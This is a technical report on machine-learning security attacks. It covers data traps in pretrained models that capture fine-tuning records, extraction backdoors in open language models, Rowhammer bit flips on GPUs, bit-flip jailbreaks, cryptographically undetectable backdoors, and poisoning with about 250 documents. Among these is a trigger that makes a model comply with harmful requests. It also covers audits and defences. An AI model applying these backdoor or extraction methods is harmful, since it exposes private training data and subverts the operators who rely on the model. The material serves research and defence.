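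An attacker can also use poisoning to corrupt membership tests, the privacy tests that check whether a text was in a model's training data. In *What Really is a Member?*, Mangaokar, Hooda and colleagues (2025) poisoned the training data of language models so that these tests gave wrong answers about chosen texts and performed much worse than random guessing. An organisation that relied on such a test could wrongly conclude that a text was, or was not, in its training data.

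### Pretrained models that capture data

Most organisations download a large pretrained model, which someone else has trained on general data, and fine-tune it by continuing the training on their own records. Feng and Tramèr (2024), in *Privacy Backdoors*, showed that whoever supplies the pretrained model can set its weights so that the model stores some of those records.

The attacker plants small units that Feng and Tramèr call data traps. A trap takes a record x, a list of numbers, and computes

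h = max(0, w · x + b)

where w is a list of weights and b a constant. During training, the algorithm works out how the model's error would change with h. Call this rate g. With a step size of η, it then changes w by −ηg · x and b by −ηg. Dividing the first change by the second gives x exactly. Suppose x = (0.3, 0.8) and ηg = 50. The weights change by −15 and −40 and the constant by −50, and the attacker, who knows the original values, computes −15/−50 = 0.3 and −40/−50 = 0.8.

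Fine-tuning goes on for thousands of steps, so later records would normally overwrite the first one. The trap avoids this by shutting itself. After it captures x, its value before the cut-off at zero falls, for any other record x′, by

ηg · (x · x′ + 1)

which is at least 50 in the example if all features are zero or positive. If the value was previously below 50 for every record, h is now always zero, and a unit with an output of zero no longer changes.

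This requires g to be positive and large. The attacker therefore connects the trap to the model's output through a very large weight, so that a captured record causes a confident and essentially random prediction. With C classes, this prediction is wrong with probability 1 − 1/C, in which case the trap closes. If the prediction is right, the trap stays open and the data in it become unreadable. The attacker also has to set b so that few records open the trap, because two records that open it in the same batch would mix.

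In a small image classifier with 64 traps, most of the recovered pictures were indistinguishable from the originals. Feng and Tramèr also recovered dozens of examples, including some questions almost word for word, from two widely used models, ViT for images and BERT for text. These attacks required reading the fine-tuned weights. An attacker limited to sending queries could tell with certainty whether a chosen record was in the data, but could reconstruct whole records only from simple networks.

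The traps take up room in the model and reduce its accuracy. Traps that fail to close can ruin the fine-tuning, and the reported results come from runs where this did not happen. A victim has no clean copy of the model for comparison, so they might attribute a modest loss of accuracy to the model itself.

Another paper with the same main title, *Privacy Backdoors* (2024), shows how tampering with pretrained models can make membership inference more effective. It recommends that developers publish checksums, which are short codes computed from a file's contents that change if anyone alters the file. Checksums would expose a doctored copy of a well-known model, but they offer no protection if the original developer is the attacker.

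### Attacks on language models

Feng and Tramèr's traps work on classifiers. Newer attacks extend the idea to models that generate text. Ordinary membership inference is a poor measure of the privacy risk in these models because, according to *Winter Soldier* (2025), it performs close to chance on large language models.

*Be Careful When Fine-tuning On Open-Source LLMs* (Zhang, Sun and colleagues, 2025) describes a backdoor that lets the publisher of an open model extract the private queries a developer later uses to fine-tune it. Before releasing the model, the attacker trains it to respond to a secret instruction by repeating a query from its training data that starts with a given word. After a developer fine-tunes the model on private queries and answers, the same instruction makes it repeat the private queries instead. Across four models, the attacker recovered up to 76.3% of 5,000 private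 queries exactly, and up to 94.9% when the opening words were known. One of the models scored 71.3% on a standard test of general knowledge both with and without the backdoor.

The attack depends on the developer training the model to predict queries as well as answers, which several popular tools do by default. Training on answers alone should therefore weaken the attack. Zhang and colleagues tried other defences, including longer fine-tuning and differential privacy, and found none that worked without making the model substantially less useful.

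In federated learning, where participants keep their data and share only weight updates, the attacker can be the server that coordinates the training. *From Efficiency to Leakage* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes an attack that hides traps in an adapter, a small set of extra weights that participants train while the rest of the model stays fixed. Each trap responds to a narrow range of inputs, so that ideally only one text changes it, and only once. The adapter adds the same amount to every feature, and the model's next step subtracts the average across features, which cancels the addition, so performance doesn't change.

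Participants often use secure aggregation, which shows the server only the sum of their updates. The server can defeat this by sending a working adapter to the victim and inactive ones to everyone else, so that almost all of the sum comes from the victim. Shi and colleagues report recovering 59% to 79% of the victim's texts, except in one setting, where they recovered 53%. The recovered texts were nearly perfect with the simplest training algorithm and garbled but largely readable with AdamW, which is more common in practice. Participants could notice the difference by comparing the adapters they received.

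An attacker may not need to control the model or know the secret. *Loss Landscape Poisoning* (Al Mamun, Doan and colleagues, 2026) assumes only that the attacker knows the secret's form, such as a sentence that gives Alice's US Social Security number. The attacker adds about 100 such sentences with wrong numbers, each preceded by text chosen so that ordinary training makes the wrong number less likely. The real number, from the victim's data, is then the only one the model can learn.

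They tested this on 100 synthetic secrets. After poisoning, GPT-2 Small, an early language model, gave 57 of them a probability above one half, and the larger Llama 2 7B did so for all 100. With clean data, neither model gave any secret a probability that high. In a test on a single secret, 100 false records worked better than 500 or 1,000, while 50 hardly worked.

These are all laboratory attacks, but sensitive data do reach real training sets. *Secret Stealing Attacks on Local LLM Fine-Tuning through Supply-Chain Model Code Backdoors* (2026), which describes an attack hidden in code that comes with a model, cites several findings by regulators. In 2026, for example, Canadian regulators found sensitive information in conversations used to fine-tune GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, despite filtering and human review.

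### What differential privacy still guarantees

DP-SGD is the standard algorithm for the noisy training described earlier. At each step, it computes how each record in a batch would change the weights, shrinks ("clips") any change larger than a limit, sums the changes, and adds random noise in proportion to the limit. Clipping caps each record's influence, and the noise hides an influence of that size.

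As explained earlier, the resulting limit on membership inference holds even if some records are false. Rearranging it shows how large ε would have to be for the attack in *Truth Serum* to succeed as well as it did:

ε ≥ ln[(true positive rate − δ) / false positive rate]

For rates of 59% and 0.1%, this gives ln 590, or about 6.4, so a training procedure with a smaller ε could not have leaked this much.

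The guarantee also holds if the pretrained model is malicious, provided that the fine-tuning is differentially private, but it weakens as ε grows. With ε = 8, e^ε is about 2,981, so at a false positive rate of 0.1% the bound allows an attacker to identify nearly every member of the training set. Developers have accepted such values because known attacks revealed much less than the theory allowed. Feng and Tramèr used a tampered image classifier to bring the actual leakage close to the theoretical limit. They conclude that an ε above 8, which one production system has used, is unsafe if the model's supplier is untrusted.

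The limit also applies to only one record at a time. If three records describe the same customer, applying the inequality three times gives her a combined limit of 3ε.

Al Mamun and colleagues claim to have bypassed differential privacy, but their attack ranked the secret number first only when the noise was so small that ε was infinite, which means there was no guarantee to bypass. They confirm that DP-SGD stopped their poisoned model from producing the secret directly, and they then had the attacker rank candidate numbers by how much the model's error rose when a digit changed. At ε = 10, the real number was among the top 100 candidates but not the top 50, and its score was below the decoys' average. The experiment shows that clipping with negligible noise does not protect a secret, which is consistent with the theory.

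### How an audit exposed a false guarantee

The proof assumes that the program clips and adds noise as described. In *Debugging Differential Privacy*, Tramèr, Terzis and colleagues (2022) tested this assumption on Backpropagation Clipping, a newly published training method with open-source code. Its developers reported 98.9% accuracy on MNIST, a set of 60,000 handwritten digits, with ε = 0.21 and δ = 0.00001. The method outperformed the previous best by a factor of 30.

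The auditors trained 100,000 models on MNIST with one mislabelled digit added and 100,000 without it. They guessed that a model had been trained on the digit whenever its error on that digit was below a threshold fixed in advance. This correctly identified 4,922 of the models trained on the digit and wrongly flagged 174 of the others. If ε had been 0.21, a false positive rate of 0.174% would have allowed a true positive rate of at most about 0.22%, but the observed rate was 4.922%.

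Some of this difference could be luck, so the auditors used confidence intervals to replace each rate with a cautious estimate. They took 4.491% as the lowest plausible true positive rate and 0.274% as the highest plausible false positive rate. The inequality then gives

ε ≥ ln[(0.04491 − 0.00001) / 0.00274] ≈ 2.79

which is more than ten times the claimed value. The chance of such a result from a program with ε = 0.21 was less than one in ten billion. They noted that 1,000 models would have been enough to reject the claim with 99% confidence, in about eight hours on one graphics processor.

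This happened because the program averaged the error over a batch of 4,096 records, which divided each record's influence by 4,096, before clipping that influence. A record could still have an influence up to the full limit after clipping, but the code calculated the noise as if the division came after the clipping, so the noise was 4,096 times too small. The developers acknowledged the mistake and began correcting it. Two other implementations had contained very similar mistakes. An insider who wanted better accuracy could make the same change on purpose, or even forge the proof of private training.

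An audit gives only a lower bound on ε, so a faulty program can pass if the attack is weak. This matters most when the fault is small. The audit in *What do you want from theory alone?* (2024) was strong enough to catch an error in the noise of a program that generates synthetic data. Its estimates of ε were 2.03 and 3.92, where the program claimed 1 and 2. *Tight Auditing of Differentially Private Machine Learning* (2023) describes a method that can distinguish a true ε of 1.57 from a claimed 1.27.

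Audits can also wrongly flag a correct program as faulty. *Revisiting the Provable-Auditable Privacy Gap of DP-SGD* (2026) warns that this might happen when auditors use some common statistical shortcuts that inflate the estimated lower bound. Large models pose another problem because they are too expensive to train a thousand times. *Privacy Audit as Bits Transmission* (2025) studies audits that need only one training run, and its method detected a fault of the same kind as the misplaced division at every privacy level tested.

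These audits examine a training procedure, so the bank can rely on one only if it also knows that the code its auditors tested produced the model in service.

### The cost in accuracy

Correcting the noise in Backpropagation Clipping made its models significantly less accurate. The error had hidden how much accuracy is lost in meeting the privacy guarantee, which suggests that unusually good accuracy at a very small ε is itself a reason to audit.

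Adding noise to protect privacy can greatly reduce a language model's accuracy. When Al Mamun and colleagues trained GPT-2 Small on clean data with ε = 10, its average error on new text was 4.77, compared with 0.68 when they added almost no noise. An error of 0.68 means that the model typically gives the correct next word or word fragment a probability of about 51%, and 4.77 means less than 1%. The model trained with ε = 10 was close to useless, though a larger model or one trained on different data might do better.

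Less demanding defences give less protection. *Truth Serum* tested one that limits how much each record's error can count during training, without adding noise. A moderate limit weakened the attack on single photographs but did nothing against the attack that poisoned half of the data. A very strict limit reduced ordinary membership inference almost to chance but lowered accuracy from 91% to 87%. Even with that limit, poisoning could triple the attacker's success at low false positive rates.

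## Memory faults that alter a deployed model's weights

To run a model, a program copies its weights from a file into a processor's memory. An attacker may be able to change this copy while the file stays intact, so a bank could train its model on clean data, test it honestly and lock away the approved file, yet still decide loans with different weights. In *GPUHammer*, Lin, Qu and Saileshwar (2025) reduced an image classifier's accuracy from about 80% to less than 0.1% by changing a single bit in memory.

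### How Rowhammer changes stored bits

Memory chips store each bit as an electric charge in a cell and arrange the cells in rows. The charge leaks away, so the chip has to refresh every row many times a second. Reading a row slightly disturbs the charge in nearby rows. If a program reads the same row thousands of times before the next refresh, a bit in a nearby row can flip. Researchers call this effect Rowhammer and have studied it in ordinary computer memory since 2014.

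Computers normally stop one program from reading or writing another's data. Rowhammer gets around this protection because the attacking program reads only its own rows of memory. Manufacturers have added circuits that detect heavily used rows and refresh their neighbours early, but each circuit can track only a limited number of rows, and attackers overload it with decoy rows.

Most large models run on graphics processing units (GPUs). Cloud companies can let several customers take turns on one GPU, a fraction of a second at a time, and one customer's data may stay in memory during another's turn. The bank's weights could therefore end up next to memory rows that another customer controls.

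### Why one bit can ruin a model

The Toronto researchers attacked models that store each weight in 16 bits. One bit gives the sign s, five give an exponent E and ten give a fraction F. Apart from a few special cases, the weight is

w = (−1)^s · 2^(E − 15) · (1 + F/1024)

For a weight of 0.5, s and F are 0 and E is 14, or 01110 in binary. If the first exponent bit flips, E becomes 11110, or 30, and the weight becomes 2^15 = 32,768. The same flip multiplies almost any weight smaller than 1 by 65,536. A flip in the fraction changes 0.5 far less, to between 0.5005 and 0.75 depending on the bit.

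Suppose this happens to the bank's weight for income, raising it from 0.1 to about 6,550 while the other nineteen weights remain 0.1 in size. If the bank measures income relative to the average, it now lends to nearly everyone above the average and refuses nearly everyone below it, regardless of the rest of the application. In a neural network, the oversized result also passes into later layers and dominates the calculations there.

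### What GPUHammer achieved

Lin, Qu and Saileshwar used an NVIDIA RTX A6000, a workstation card with 48 GB of GDDR6 memory divided into several hundred banks (blocks of rows). They searched four banks for about 30 hours each and found eight cells that they could flip.

They then used four of these cells to attack five well-known image classifiers. Two cells lined up with the top exponent bit of a weight and two with a fraction bit. The table gives each model's test accuracy for two of the four cells. Each figure is the worst result from 50 attempts, each on a different weight.

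| Model | Before | After a flip in the top exponent bit | After a flip in the fraction |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 56.66% | 0.10% | 56.64% |
| VGG16 | 72.22% | 0.08% | 72.20% |
| ResNet50 | 80.26% | 0.08% | 80.24% |
| DenseNet161 | 77.20% | 0.08% | 77.20% |
| InceptionV3 | 69.92% | 0.04% | 69.84% |

The exponent flip left all five models no more accurate than random guessing, which would be right 0.1% of the time because the models choose among 1,000 classes. The attacker did not need to study the models to find a sensitive weight. After eight attempts at arbitrary weights, the models had lost more than 99% of their accuracy on average. The attack failed on models that store weights in 32 bits, but only because none of the cells found lined up with their top exponent bit. Lin and colleagues expect a longer search to find one that does.

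The attacker could run ordinary programs on the same GPU as the victim, without administrator rights. The attack required error correction to be off and relied on a popular memory manager that immediately reuses freed space, which let the attacker place the victim's weights on a weak memory cell. An A100 server card and an RTX 3080 laptop card showed no bit flips, though three cards are a small sample. Lin and colleagues explain that GPU memory is soldered in place, so testing more of it means buying more GPUs.

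The researchers told NVIDIA about the problem in January 2025. NVIDIA confirmed it and in July advised customers to switch on error-correcting code (ECC), which stores extra check bits so the hardware can repair a flipped bit. According to TechSpot's *Nvidia workstation GPUs fall to first-ever GDDR6 Rowhammer bit-flip attack*, the advice covered several generations of workstation and data-centre cards. NVIDIA added that the risk "varies based on DRAM device, platform, design specification, and system settings" (The Hacker News, 2025).

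ECC would have corrected all eight flips, but on the A6000 it takes up 6.25% of the memory, or 3 GB. In the researchers' tests, it also slowed machine learning tasks by 3% to 10% and reduced the rate at which the GPU can move data by up to 12%. Operators often leave it off for these reasons.

### How changed bits can install a backdoor

Some attacks flip bits to install a backdoor, which is less noticeable than making the model suddenly get everything wrong. The attacker needs no access to training. *Aegis* (2023), a paper on defences, describes one such attack, called TBT. The attacker finds the neurons in the network's final layer that most influence the target class, designs a trigger that strongly activates them, and flips bits in the weights that connect them to that class. Another attack, TA-LBF, which *Aegis* considers even stealthier, needs no trigger and makes the model misclassify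 one chosen input.

These attacks change multiple bits, but OneFlip, published in 2025, installs a backdoor by changing only one and barely affects the model's accuracy on ordinary inputs.

The bank's model shows how such a small change can be enough. Suppose one of its twenty features records whether the applicant holds a discontinued savings account. The feature is 1 for two of the 2,000 people in the test set and 0 for everyone else, and its weight is 0.1. In 16-bit form the exponent of 0.1 is 01011. Flipping the middle bit changes the exponent to 01111 and multiplies the weight by 16, to 1.6. With a cut-off of 0.5, almost anyone who claims to have the account now gets a loan. Even if the bank repeated its full accuracy test on the altered model, the result could change by at most two records in 2,000, or 0.1 percentage points.

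A hidden attack is harder to carry out than a visible one because the attacker has to know the weights and flip one particular bit in one particular direction, whereas GPUHammer could hit almost any weight. Precise bit flips might also remove a language model's safety training. *PrisonBreak* (Coalson, Woo and colleagues, 2025) describes using at most 25 chosen bit flips to "jailbreak" large language models, which means getting them to answer requests they should refuse.

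### Attacks in 2026 that overcome error correction

Three attacks published in 2026, GPUBreach, GDDRHammer and GeForge, targeted the GPU's page tables instead of models. Page tables record which memory belongs to which program. An attacker who corrupts one can reach other programs' memory and eventually take over the whole computer. Error-correcting code (ECC) memory still stopped all three attacks, because they produced too few bit flips for two to occur close together.

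*GPUThor* (Lin, Qu and colleagues, 2026) removed that obstacle. With ECC off, its attack caused about 114,000 bit flips per gigabyte on an A6000, compared with 16 for GPUHammer. On an A5000 it caused about 378,000.

This also makes hidden attacks on unprotected cards more realistic. GPUHammer could shift the victim's data only in steps of 256 bytes, so a chosen bit always keeps the same position among the 2,048 in a step. If weak cells were spread evenly over these positions and both directions of flip, about one in 4,096 would suit a given target. At GPUHammer's rate, an attacker would expect 0.2 suitable cells on the whole card. At GPUThor's rate, there would be about 28 in every gigabyte. The real spread is less even, but the difference between the two rates is large enough to matter.

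NVIDIA does not publish its ECC method, so the researchers had to infer it. Each 16 bytes of data, enough for eight 16-bit weights, appear to have one byte of check bits. The hardware can use these to correct one flipped bit and detect two. However, three flipped bits can look like a single error in a different bit. The hardware then flips that fourth bit, which was correct, and the error counter records a successful repair.

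Lin and colleagues ran the attack on four memory banks of an A6000 with ECC on. They caused 94 errors that the hardware detected but could not correct, about one an hour, and one silent error. Each of the 94 errors stopped every program on the GPU and forced a reset. The researchers estimate that a sustained attack could make a cloud machine unavailable for 5.5 hours a day. The bank would lose service, but its model would not go on making wrong decisions.

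After about four days of preparation, the researchers also used both types of error to gain administrator access to the host computer. The silent error worked even with an IOMMU enabled. An IOMMU is hardware that restricts which parts of the computer's main memory a device such as a GPU can reach. The detected errors left the corrupted data usable for only about 10 milliseconds, which was long enough only when the IOMMU was off.

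These Rowhammer attacks did not alter a model's weights when error-correcting code (ECC) was enabled, but an administrator can overwrite any weight directly, without Rowhammer. An administrator can also overwrite the logs, the stored test results and the program that checks the weights. For the bank, this would be a common-cause failure, because the same access could corrupt both the model and the controls meant to detect the change.

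The Next Web's *GPUThor breaks the error correction Nvidia recommended against Rowhammer* says the attack gives administrator control with ECC on for four card models. That goes further than the evidence. The researchers rented the other three cards, and the cloud provider gave them no way to switch ECC on. (A customer worried about Rowhammer would have had the same problem.)

Newer hardware has resisted these attacks better so far. GPUThor caused no flips on cards from NVIDIA's later Ada generation, on an RTX 4090 with GDDR6X memory or on an A30 server card with HBM2 memory. HotHardware's *NVIDIA GPU Security Flaw* reports that cards with GDDR6X and GDDR7 also seemed safe from the earlier 2026 attacks. Lin and colleagues caution that the cards they could not flip may have a different built-in defence that requires a more sophisticated attack. Kamadan, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *ECC.fail*,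 also mounted Rowhammer attacks on ordinary server memory with ECC.

### What tests at approval and loading miss

Approval tests cover the weights that were in memory on the day of the test. The bank assumes that the same file will always produce the same behaviour, and usually verifies the file with a hash, a checksum that is very hard to forge. The program computes the hash when it loads the model and compares it with the approved value. If the developer has signed the file, the program checks the signature at the same time. If a bit flips in memory an hour later, the file still matches its hash, and the program may run for months before it loads the file again.

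Restarting the program also destroys the evidence, because it replaces the faulty weights in memory with clean ones from the file. An investigator who then retests the model will measure the full 85.5% accuracy and may conclude that the complaints had another cause. To investigate properly, the bank would need a copy of the weights that were in memory when the decisions went wrong.

Drift monitoring would detect the visible kind of failure, because scores in the thousands differ sharply from the reference distribution. How soon depends on how often the bank computes its index, and with a monthly calculation, the bank could make thousands of bad decisions first. Monitoring would probably never detect the savings-account backdoor, which affects only the few people who use it.

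### Comparing the defences

| Safeguard | What it catches | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Hash checked at loading | Changes to the file | Anything that happens in memory afterwards |
| Error-correcting memory | One or two flipped bits in 16 bytes | Some groups of three or more |
| Repeated hash of the weights in memory | Any change still present when the check runs | Decisions made since the last check |
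| Known-answer inputs | Faults that affect the chosen inputs | A backdoor whose trigger is not among them |
| Tenant isolation | Nothing, but it keeps strangers' data away from the weights | Hostile programs on the bank's own side |

Repeating the hash at regular intervals limits the damage to a known period. If the bank decides 600 applications an hour and checks the weights every hour, a flip at a random moment affects 300 decisions on average. When a check fails, the bank knows to review the decisions made since the last successful check, when the weights were last known to be correct. The bank has to keep the approved hash, and preferably the checking program, on a different machine. Otherwise an intruder with administrator rights can make every check succeed.

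Known-answer inputs are stored cases for which the bank already knows the model's output. Running them takes little compute and reveals a collapse in accuracy immediately. After GPUHammer's exponent flip, the model still correctly labeled only about 0.1% of the pictures it had labeled correctly before, so testing one of those pictures would nearly always have revealed the fault. Hidden changes are harder to find this way. If the savings-account backdoor affects one applicant in 1,000, the bank needs about 3,000 randomly chosen cases for a 95% chance of including an affected applicant.

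The bank can detect changed weights much more reliably by comparing exact scores instead of decisions. Because the model is a simple sum, one invented applicant with nonzero values for all twenty features is enough to reveal a change in any single weight. In a neural network, many neurons output zero for a given input, and changing the weights applied to those zeros does not affect the network's output for that input. A varied set of inputs covers more neurons but is not guaranteed to cover them all.

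Isolation prevents the attack instead of detecting it. NVIDIA offers one mode that physically divides a GPU's memory among customers and another that reserves whole GPUs for one customer. Either would have blocked GPUHammer, which works only when the attacker's data and the victim's are in the same memory bank. Neither mode protects a lender that installs a malicious program. GPUThor's attack on the host computer assumed such a program on a machine with a single customer.

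Lin, Qu and Saileshwar mention checksums and "honeypot" neurons, which act as bait for an attacker, as possible defences, but did not test either against GPUHammer. Researchers have tested ECC against real Rowhammer attacks. Attacks had defeated it in ordinary computer memory before GPUThor became the first to do so on a GPU. An administrator can also use ECC's error counters as an alarm by watching for a sudden rise in corrected errors, which would have accompanied even the silent error. However, the counter becomes unreliable after a few thousand corrections.

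NVIDIA revised its advice in August 2026. OSG (2026), which runs a shared pool of computers for researchers, told its members that ECC should not count as a complete mitigation. NVIDIA now recommends combining ECC with an IOMMU, monitoring for memory errors and unexpected resets, and a review of who shares each GPU. A driver update alone will not fix the problem because the weakness is in the memory chips.

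### How close these attacks are to real misuse

All of these attacks are laboratory demonstrations. When NVIDIA gave its first advice in 2025, TechSpot noted that nobody was exploiting the weakness. In *GPUThor*, an article for the security company Kaspersky, Root (2026) still describes this type of attack as "largely theoretical". An attacker has to get a program onto the right model of card and, if ECC is on, spend days preparing. Someone who only wants to defraud a lender has easier options, such as lying on an application.

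The effort required is falling, though. With ECC off, taking over a computer through an A6000 took almost 22 hours with GPUHammer's method and just over a minute with GPUThor's. According to The Next Web, the researchers plan to release GPUThor's code on 15 November 2026, after which others will be able to try it without repeating the research.

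## Backdoors that ordinary testing does not find

The savings-account backdoor came from a bit that flipped in memory after approval. Whoever supplies the training data or trains the model can also insert a backdoor before approval. The bank's approval tests then run on weights that already contain the backdoor, but will usually miss it.

### Why a test set rarely contains the trigger

If a fraction p of ordinary inputs contains the trigger, then n random tests include at least one such input with probability

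1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

which is close to np when np is small. If the trigger occurs in one input in a billion, a million random tests meet it with a probability of about 0.1%. For a 95% chance, the tester would need about three billion tests. The bank's 2,000 test records would include the trigger with a probability of 0.0002%.

Even if the trigger appeared once during testing, it would hardly help testers find the backdoor. A model that is right 85.5% of the time makes about 145,000 ordinary mistakes in a million tests, and the backdoor would add one more. The trigger's rarity in ordinary data hides the backdoor from testing but doesn't make it less useful to the attacker, who can put the trigger into an application at any time.

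### A backdoor built like a digital signature

Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) proved in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* that no practical search, however clever, can find the trigger for some backdoors. Their example is a bank that hires an outside company to train its loan classifier. The company keeps a secret key that lets it get any application approved by changing a few minor details, such as the last digits of the requested amount. It could sell this service to applicants.

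The proof relies on digital signatures. A signer has a secret key and publishes a matching verification key. The signer uses the secret key to compute a code, called the signature, from a message, and anyone can use the verification key to check that the signature belongs to the message. Without the secret key, nobody can feasibly produce a valid signature for a new message, even after seeing many signed messages.

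The company builds the check into the model. It treats one part of the application as a message m and some unimportant digits as a possible signature z. If h is the honest classifier, the bank receives

h̃(m, z) = "approve" if z is a valid signature of m, and h(m, z) otherwise

An ordinary applicant's stray digits practically never form a valid signature, so the two classifiers agree. If one in 2¹²⁸ values of z is valid, a bank that ran a billion random tests a second for a billion years would have less than a one in ten trillion chance of finding one. A cleverer search would fail too, because any efficient method of finding a valid z could also be used to forge signatures. The input must have room for a signature, which a photograph has but a short form with rounded numbers may not.

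The theorem holds for every training procedure if one-way functions, which are easy to compute but infeasible to reverse, exist. Much of modern cryptography depends on them, though nobody has proved that they exist. Even a tester who can query both the original classifier and the altered one cannot feasibly find an input on which they differ. The backdoor is also hard to copy, since seeing applications that the company has already altered does not help anyone else alter a new one.

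This version does not conceal the signature check in the network's weights. An expert who read them might recognise the check, but would still be unable to produce an input that passes it.

### When the observer can see the weights

The paper's other main result covers observers who have the weights and the training data, but only for particular kinds of model. One is a network with a single hidden layer of cosines, known as random Fourier features:

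h(x) = sign( Σᵢ wᵢ · cos(2π(gᵢ · x + bᵢ)) )

The algorithm draws the numbers gᵢ and bᵢ at random and never changes them. Training sets only the wᵢ. A malicious trainer follows this algorithm exactly, on the client's own data, but draws the random numbers from a distribution with a hidden pattern. Adding a secret key to any input x then shifts every gᵢ · x by almost exactly a half, give or take a whole number. Because

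cos(2π(t + ½)) = −cos(2πt)

every term in the sum changes sign, and so does the decision.

Telling these numbers from truly random ones would require solving lattice problems, which cryptographers consider hard enough to protect data even from quantum computers. The paper sketches a similar backdoor for networks with one hidden layer of units of the form max(0, …), which depends on the difficulty of finding a planted clique, a fully connected group of nodes hidden in a random graph.

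| | Observer can only query the model | Observer also sees the weights |
|---|---|---|
| Models covered | Any classifier | Two types of network with one hidden layer of random features |
| Assumption | One-way functions exist | Lattice problems, or finding a planted clique, are hard |
| What the attacker alters | The delivered model | Only the random numbers used in training |
| Can others reuse the trigger? | No | Yes, because the same key works on every input |
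| Does it survive further training? | It can | Not known |

Neither type of network resembles a modern language model, in which training adjusts all the weights. *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) lists later work that comes closer. In 2024, Draguns and colleagues built cryptographic functions directly into the weights of a transformer, the type of network behind language models. They claimed that even a defender who has the weights cannot elicit the hidden behaviour. This is a weaker property than undetectability, because the defender might still be able to tell that a backdoor exists.

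The 2022 results undermine some other checks. Cryptographic proof that the company ran the agreed program on the agreed data would not be enough if the company chose the random numbers, so the bank would have to supply them or generate them jointly with the company. Robustness certificates are affected too, because even if a training method produced models that no small change of input could fool, an attacker could deliver a model that looks the same but that the holder of the key can fool on every input.

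A backdoor can survive further training. Goldwasser and colleagues show how to rewrite any network, with one extra layer and identical outputs, so that changing any single weight has no effect and training leaves every weight unchanged. A bank that fine-tuned such a model would find that the training had not changed it, which ought to make the bank suspicious.

### Removing a backdoor without finding it

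The same paper considers a defence called smoothing, which averages the model's outputs over many slightly altered copies of an input. The alterations can corrupt a signature hidden in the input's last digits. But the defender has to know roughly how large the attacker's changes are, and stronger smoothing reduces accuracy.

*Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2024) describes a further weakness of smoothing. A malicious supplier can make the model wrong for everyone who closely resembles a chosen applicant. The average is then also wrong, but the model's overall accuracy barely changes.

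One proposed defence is meant to remove backdoors without detecting them, much as washing one's hands removes germs without anyone having to see them. It comes from an old technique for correcting unreliable programs. Suppose a program adds whole numbers, with results wrapping around at some maximum as on a clock, and is wrong for 15% of inputs. To compute x + y, the user picks a random number u, has the program compute x + u and y − u, and then has it add the two results. Each of the three calls involves random-looking numbers and fails 15% of the time, so the final answer is right at least 55% of the time. Repeating this with new values of u and taking the most common answer makes an error very unlikely.

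For a model like the bank's linear score, the defender can work out the score of a suspicious application without submitting it. The defender picks two random points that lie on a straight line with the application, gets their scores from the model and extends the line. If the score is 0.42 at a distance of 1 from the application and 0.56 at a distance of 3 in the same direction, it rises by 0.07 per unit, so the application's own score should be 0.35. A backdoor that would have raised it to 0.9 has no effect. The defender repeats this with other pairs and takes the median, in case some of the points are also corrupt.

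This method needs only query access and does not assume that the supplier is honest. It assumes that the true outcomes follow a nearly linear rule and that inputs are spread evenly over a known region, which is rarely true of loan applicants. It also magnifies small errors. The basic version guarantees only that the error is at most 20 times the number of features times the model's usual error, which is 400 times the usual error for the bank's twenty features. Another version produces an entire clean model when the true rule is simple in a different way, such as a shallow decision tree. Nobody knows a comparably simple rule for what a language model should write, so its owner cannot use these methods.

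### How few documents can plant a backdoor

Language models are also exposed because developers train them on huge amounts of text from the public web. Researchers used to describe poisoning as a percentage of the training data, and even 0.1% of a large model's data is more text than most attackers could supply. In October 2025, Souly, Rando and colleagues from the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute reported in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* that the percentage hardly matters. They trained 72 models from scratch with 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents scattered through the data.

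The models had between 600 million and 13 billion weights, and the training sets had between 6 and 260 billion tokens (words or word fragments). Each size of model had a standard training set of about 20 tokens per weight, and the two smaller sizes were also trained on half and double that amount. The 250 poisoned documents contained about 420,000 tokens in total, which gives these shares of the standard training sets:

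| Weights in the model | Training tokens | Share from 250 poisoned documents |
|---|---|---|
| 600 million | 12 billion | 0.0035% |
| 2 billion | 40 billion | 0.0011% |
| 7 billion | 140 billion | 0.0003% |
| 13 billion | 260 billion | 0.00016% |

The attack failed with 100 documents but worked with 250 at every model size. The largest model had seen more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest, but this did not noticeably protect it. The attacks on fairness, by contrast, had their largest effects when half of the training set was false. A likely reason for the difference is that ordinary text never contains the trigger, so the model sees no examples that contradict the attacker's, whereas genuine loan records about similar people do contradict the false ones.

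The backdoor made the model write gibberish after the trigger. The researchers measured this by perplexity, which is roughly the number of words a reader would be choosing among when guessing each next word. They counted a rise of 50 as success, and the perplexity of the poisoned models' output rose by more than 200. They chose gibberish because they could measure it during pretraining, before any fine-tuning. Such a backdoor could disrupt a service, but making a model leak data or write insecure code might take more or fewer than 250 documents.

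Souly and colleagues also ran smaller experiments with other behaviours. They continued training an existing model with 6.9 billion weights and taught it to switch from English to German at a trigger. They also fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an openly available model, to comply with harmful requests when the trigger was present and refuse them otherwise. The number of poisoned examples again mattered much more than their share of the training data. In the fine-tuning experiment, increasing the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples made little difference to the attack's success. However, the attacker's examples in that experiment were part of the safety training itself, so the backdoor did not have to persist through it.

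It is not yet known whether a backdoor planted during pretraining would survive the later stages of training. Further training on clean text slowly weakened the language-switching backdoor, and how quickly depended on how the poison had been mixed in. Souly and colleagues call earlier findings on safety training inconclusive. One study found that gibberish backdoors survived safety training in models of up to 7 billion weights. In another, by Anthropic, backdoors persisted more often in larger models, but the researchers had not planted them during pretraining. Souly and colleagues say they have not demonstrated a complete attack, from a poisoned web page to a finished assistant. They expect poisoning to become easier as models grow, but they trained no model larger than 13 billion weights, and many models in use are larger.

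Getting 250 documents into a training set looks feasible. By one estimate, an attacker could alter up to 6.5% of the text that developers take from Wikipedia, or about 0.27% of one widely used training set. Filtering the data before training can fail to remove the poison. In *Phantom Transfer* (Draganov, Dur and colleagues, 2026), an attack survived all 11 data-level defences tested.

### Why poisoned data cannot hide a cryptographic trigger

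Poisoning has a limitation that a dishonest model supplier does not face. Kaneko argues that a poisoner has to use labelled examples to teach the model a rule for recognising triggers. A defender with as many labelled examples could run the same training and learn the same rule. If the rule is too hard for the defender to learn this way, it is also too hard for the attacker to install.

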